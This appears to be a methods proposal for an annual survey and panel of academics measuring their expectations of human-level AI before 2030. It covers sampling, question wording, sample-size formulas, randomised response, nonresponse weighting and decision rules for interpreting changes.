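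The study also needs a written rule about who counts as an academic. In *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022) surveyed academics in the Netherlands. They accepted anyone who did research for at least eight hours a week on average, from doctoral candidates to full professors. The new study could use the same rule and also require that a university pay at least half of the person's salary. If it records any company that pays the rest, other researchers can recalculate the results under a different rule.

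In the first round, the team asks respondents for an e-mail address they will keep if they change jobs, so that it can keep contacting them as a panel. The fresh sample comes from the departments' current websites, so it includes new staff.

### What to ask

The questionnaire has to be short. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities, offered economists and AI specialists $100 an hour to complete a survey that took eight hours on average. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted completed it, about 3%, compared with 15% for the much shorter AI Impacts survey of 2023.

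Four questions would be enough:

- Do machines already exist that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers? (This is the AI Impacts definition of HLMI, including the instruction to ignore adoption.)
- If not, how likely is it that they will exist before 1 January 2030, within five years from today, and before 1 January 2035?
- What are the answers to the first two questions if physical work doesn't count?
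- What percentage of academics in your field would say that the machines in the first question already exist, or give them at least a 50% chance of existing before 2030?

The team asks for probabilities because it wants to know about a particular date, and people who think the machines will never exist can answer 0%. The first question lets people say that HLMI has already arrived. The third question shows whether a short timeline depends on leaving out robots. The third should also specify that machines must work as cheaply and reliably as people do today, as Karger and colleagues did for the abilities in their scenarios.

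The team wants forecasts that allow for wars or deliberate slowdowns, so it should leave out the AI Impacts instruction to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science. This makes the results harder to compare with the AI Impacts series, but the surveys cover different populations anyway.

Before the first round, the team should watch some neuroscientists answer the questions while explaining aloud what they think each one means. Grace says that AI Impacts tested its questions this way. After this testing, the wording must not change. The team also shouldn't show respondents any earlier results. Karger and colleagues showed respondents an earlier expert panel's prediction about the pace of AI before asking for their own forecast, which may have pulled answers towards that prediction.

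The main result is the pre-2030 share, but a 50% threshold leaves out people just below it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* mentions that Eli Lifland's median date was once about 2031, which put him outside the group that expected HLMI by 2030 even though his timeline was short by most standards. The team should therefore also publish the average probability of HLMI before 2030 and the shares who give it at least 10% and at least 25%.

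Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments would come too late to inform decisions if AI transforms society in the late 2020s. To get results sooner, the team could divide each year's invitations at random into four batches and send one every quarter. The survey would then detect a sudden change in opinion within months of a new model's release, but only if the change was large, because each batch would be small.

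### How many answers the team needs

Suppose 10% of AI researchers belong to the pre-2030 group in the first year, and the team wants to be able to detect a rise to 15%. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of reporting a change when nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For two separate samples, the number of answers needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

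where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and 0.84 to the 80%. With shares of 0.10 and 0.15,

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 = 682

or about 680 answers in each sample. The number depends mostly on the size of the change:

| First share | Second share | Answers needed in each sample |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5% | 2,500 |
| 10% | 15% | 680 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 15% | 20% | 900 |

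A panel usually needs fewer people, because the team compares each person with themselves. Suppose 7% of the panel join the pre-2030 group between two rounds and 2% leave it, again a net rise of five points. The number of people who must answer twice is

n = [1.96 × √0.09 + 0.84 × √(0.09 − 0.05²)]² / 0.05² = 280

The 0.09 is the total share who switch in either direction. If 18% joined the group and 13% left it, the net rise would be the same, but the team would need about 970 people, slightly more than the 900 needed in each of two separate samples to detect a rise from 15% to 20%. So a panel saves effort only if most people give consistent answers.

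The team would need to send about 6,800 invitations to get 680 answers if 10% of people reply, which is a reasonable assumption for academics. Gopalakrishna and colleagues sent 63,778 e-mails and received 6,813 completed questionnaires, about 11%. The response rate was 21.2% at the eight institutions that supported the survey by supplying staff addresses. *Explaining variance in perceived research misbehavior* is based on a survey of 7,548 academics in Amsterdam, 17% of whom gave usable answers. At that rate, the team would need only about 4,000 invitations.

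The 680 respondents to the first round can also serve as the initial panel. For 280 of them to answer again, the team has to retain 41%. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel retained a larger share than that over nine months, but Zhang's follow-up of the 2016 respondents retained a much smaller share over three years, so the team should survey the panel every year.

### Getting candid answers

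A survey company should contact the respondents and collect their answers for the team. In the Dutch survey, the company sent the invitations, the researchers never handled the e-mail addresses, and the company didn't store IP addresses. It handed over the anonymous answers only after the researchers had published their analysis plan. In a panel, the team also has to link each person's answers across years, so the company can give every respondent a random code and keep the list that connects codes to names.

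To find out whether academics hide their views, the team can adapt the 2016 donation experiment, in which some people expected that a researcher might discuss their choice with them. The team would tell a random half of respondents that it may show their answers, with their names, to colleagues in their department. The other half would answer anonymously. The warning has to be true, so the team would need ethics board approval and would have to share a few answers. The team should also count how many people quit after reading the warning, because the two halves would no longer be comparable if people with short timelines were more likely to quit.

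Only the anonymous half measures what academics believe, so the 680 answers must all come from that half. Each field therefore needs 1,360 answers a year, which would take 13,600 invitations at a 10% response rate. The two fields together need 2,720 answers, slightly fewer than AI Impacts collected in 2023. Paying $50 per answer would cost about $136,000 a year.

Suppose the pre-2030 share is 15% in the anonymous half in both 2027 and 2028, but rises from 8% to 14% in the half who expect colleagues to see their answers. Academics would have become more willing to admit to short timelines, even though no more of them held that view. If the average guess in the final question, about colleagues, rose from 5% to 12% over the same period, academics' impression of their field would be getting closer to what the field already believed.

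### Randomised response

Some people may not trust a promise of anonymity. In 1965, the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a method that protects them even if someone sees their answer. Each respondent tosses two coins in private. Anyone who gets two heads (a one-in-four chance) says whether this statement is true: "I do *not* think human-level AI is more likely than not before 2030." Everyone else responds to the same statement without the "not". The team sees only "yes" or "no", and doesn't know which statement the person was answering.

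If a share π of academics belong to the pre-2030 group, the proportion who answer "yes" will be about

λ = 0.75 × π + 0.25 × (1 − π)

The team observes λ and calculates π = (λ − 0.25) / 0.5. If 30% answer "yes", the true share is (0.30 − 0.25) / 0.5, or 10%. Only a quarter of the people who answer "yes" then belong to the group, so a "yes" reveals little about any one person.

This protection makes the estimate less precise. *Optimal Differentially Private Mechanisms for Randomised Response* (2016) includes a formula for the variance of Warner's estimate, a measure of how much it would vary from sample to sample. With these numbers, the variance is 0.84/n, where n is the number of answers, compared with 0.09/n for a direct question. The method therefore needs about nine times as many answers for the same precision. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take about 5,400 answers in each sample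 instead of 680.

The Dutch survey shows the same loss of precision in practice. Gopalakrishna and colleagues used randomised response to ask about faking data, and estimated that 4.3% had done so, with a 95% interval from 2.9% to 5.7%. When they asked directly about inadequate research designs, the share who often used them was also 4.3%, but the interval was narrower, from 3.9% to 4.9%. They used randomised response only for their two most sensitive questions because such questions take longer to answer.

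*Cryptographic Randomized Response Techniques* describes a version that needs fewer answers because it has a smaller variance. It replaces the opposite statement with a harmless question. For example, people who get two heads could say whether they were born between January and March. If a quarter of people were, this version would need only about 2.3 times as many answers as a direct question. But it protects people less, because 59% of those who said "yes" would belong to the group, compared with 25% in Warner's version.

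In *A Note on a Simple and Practical Randomized Response Framework*, Peeters, Lensvelt-Mulders and Lasthuizen (2019) extend the method to numerical answers, such as probabilities, and argue that it may work better on a computer. But if the survey software makes the random choice, respondents have to trust that it doesn't keep a record, whereas they don't have to trust anybody if they toss their own coins.

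Randomised response is worth using only if many people would lie on an ordinary anonymous form. Suppose the true share is 10% and 680 people answer. Warner's method would typically miss by about 3.5 percentage points because of chance. A direct question would typically miss by only about one point, plus any error from people hiding the truth. The direct question is therefore more accurate unless about a third or more of the people in that 10% deny it. With 6,800 answers, Warner's method would be better even if only about a tenth of them denied it.

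It is hard to believe that a third of academics with short timelines would lie to a survey company about a forecast. The team should begin with direct questions and consider randomised response only if the half who expect colleagues to see their answers report much longer timelines than the anonymous half. Even that gap would show only that people hide their views from colleagues. They might still answer an anonymous survey truthfully, so the gap would justify testing randomised response on a few thousand people but not changing the main question.

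The team should also avoid combining several methods in one questionnaire. *Estimating the prevalence of researcher misconduct* surveyed 187 British academics using two indirect methods alongside direct questions. Only about half completed each part, too few to estimate a share of 10% with any precision.

### People who do not reply

Weighting corrects for low response rates in some groups. In the economic-forecasting study, 57% of the economists Karger and colleagues wanted to represent had more than 20 years' experience, compared with 26% of those who took part. North Americans made up 35% of participants instead of 55%. The researchers gave more weight to the answers of experienced economists and North Americans until the sample matched the invitation list on both traits.

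Weighting changed some forecasts little and others more. In the scenario where AI progresses rapidly, it lowered the economists' median forecast for economic growth by 2050 from 4.0% to 3.5% a year, and their forecast for the share of people in work or looking for it from 58% to 55%. Weighting also reduces precision, because a few people's answers count for a lot. Correcting for experience alone would make the 69 economists about as informative as 46 with equal weights.

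In the new study, the team could weight responses by rank and region, which it can find on staff pages. Suppose doctoral students are 40% of the list but 60% of respondents, and that 20% of students and 10% of other academics belong to the pre-2030 group. The unweighted share in that group would be 16%, while weighting would give the true figure, 14%. If students were only 50% of respondents the following year, the unweighted share would fall to 15% although nobody had changed their mind.

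Weighting can't correct for differences that don't appear on a staff page. In *Selection in Surveys* (2021), Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues compared answers to a survey about work with official records for the whole population. People who took part differed greatly from people who didn't, and adjusting for observable traits didn't remove the differences. The researchers had also offered people randomly chosen payments to take part, and could detect the bias from the survey alone by comparing answers across payment levels.

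The team could do the same by offering a random half of its invitees $50 and the rest $150. Suppose the larger payment raises the response rate from 10% to 20%. In the $50 group, 15% of those who reply expect human-level AI before 2030, and in the $150 group, 13% do. Of every 100 people offered $150, ten would have replied for $50 and ten replied only for the extra money. The share among this second ten is

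(20 × 0.13 − 10 × 0.15) / 10 = 0.11

or 11%. If the 80 people who still didn't reply resemble them, the true share in the whole list is about 11.4%, not 15%. But the people who refuse $150 may be different again, so the team should treat this as a better guess, not a measurement. With 340 answers in the $50 group and 680 in the other, it could only reliably detect a gap of about six or seven points.

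Grace mentions that AI Impacts could still try paying some people much more than $50. The 2023 pilot can't replace that test, because Grace and colleagues later offered the $50 to the unpaid group too, which left no unpaid group for comparison.

Comparing early and late replies is a cheaper way to check for nonresponse bias. In 2022, AI Impacts' response rate rose from 8–9% to about 17% after several reminders, so roughly half of its respondents needed prompting. If the share with short timelines is lower among people who reply only after the third reminder, it is probably lower still among people who never reply. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) turns this idea into an estimate that uses only respondents' data. However, late repliers may just be busier than others, and a striking new model released between the first invitation and the last reminder could also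 change their answers. The team should therefore send reminders one week earlier to a randomly chosen half of the people invited, so that it can separate the effect of the reminder from that of the date.

The team will have to deal with contradictory answers. In a 2027 survey, someone might give a 40% chance of HLMI before 2030 but a 30% chance within five years. These can't both be right, because the five-year period ends in 2032. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 196 people gave lower probabilities for later dates, and Grace and colleagues removed those answers.

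Karger and colleagues checked for contradictory forecasts, such as an overall forecast that lay outside the range of the same person's forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. They e-mailed the people who had made them, who could revise their forecasts or leave them. They then removed the contradictory forecasts that people didn't revise, which left 64 of the 69 economists in the results for growth. The corrections had little effect. The median growth forecast for 2030 under rapid progress changed from 3.5% to 3.3%.

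The proposed survey is anonymous, so the software should point out contradictions immediately. It should flag three kinds: a lower probability for a later date than for an earlier one, a higher probability for HLMI than for the same standard without physical work, and a claim that HLMI already exists but the easier version doesn't. It shouldn't flag answers just because they are unusual, since a sceptic who has to confirm 0%, or a believer who has to confirm 95%, might move towards the middle.

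### How to read the result

The team should publish its rules before it sees any answers. It calculates the change in the pre-2030 share between the anonymous halves of two fresh samples, together with a 95% confidence interval. It then applies these rules in order:

- If the whole interval is above zero, the share has grown.
- If the whole interval is below zero, the share has declined.
- If the interval includes zero and lies entirely between −5 and +5 points, there has been no important change.
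- Otherwise, the result is undecided.

The table shows how this would work if the first share were 10% and each sample had 680 answers.

| Second share | Change | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | +5 points | +1.5 to +8.5 | Growth |
| 13% | +3 points | −0.4 to +6.4 | Undecided |
| 10.5% | +0.5 points | −2.7 to +3.7 | No important change |
| 6% | −4 points | −6.9 to −1.1 | Decline |

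The "undecided" result matters because a small survey can easily miss a real change. Without it, someone could report a rise from 10% to 13% as proof that opinion had not changed.

The share of academics who expect HLMI before 2030 can fall simply because 2030 is getting closer. A decline should therefore be compared with answers to the five-year question, whose end date moves forward with each survey. If the pre-2030 share falls while the share who expect HLMI within five years stays the same, academics haven't become more sceptical about the technology.

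The team should count separately the academics who expect HLMI before 2030 and those who say it already exists. If only the second number rises, academics have changed their judgement of current systems, or of what the definition requires, and a headline saying that their forecasts have changed would be wrong.

Comparing the panel with the fresh sample then shows where a change came from. If the share rises in both, at least some academics have changed their minds. If it rises only in the fresh sample, the rise probably comes from newcomers. If it rises only in the panel, the team should check whether the people who changed their minds have left their universities.

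The team will run about ten comparisons each year, counting both fields, several thresholds and the different question versions. If nothing had changed and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one looking significant. The team should therefore name one main test for each field, the change in the pre-2030 share between fresh samples, and treat the others as exploratory.

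The team should ask about 2030 for the last time in January 2029. By then, the group would include only people who think HLMI already exists or give it at least a 50% chance of arriving within twelve months. From January 2030, the main question becomes "before 1 January 2035". Respondents will have been answering that question since 2027, so the team will have three years of results for comparison. In January 2030, "before 2035" and "within five years" mean almost the same thing, so nearly the same share of respondents should expect HLMI under either wording. Any larger difference would be a wording effect, which the team can measure before relying on the new date.
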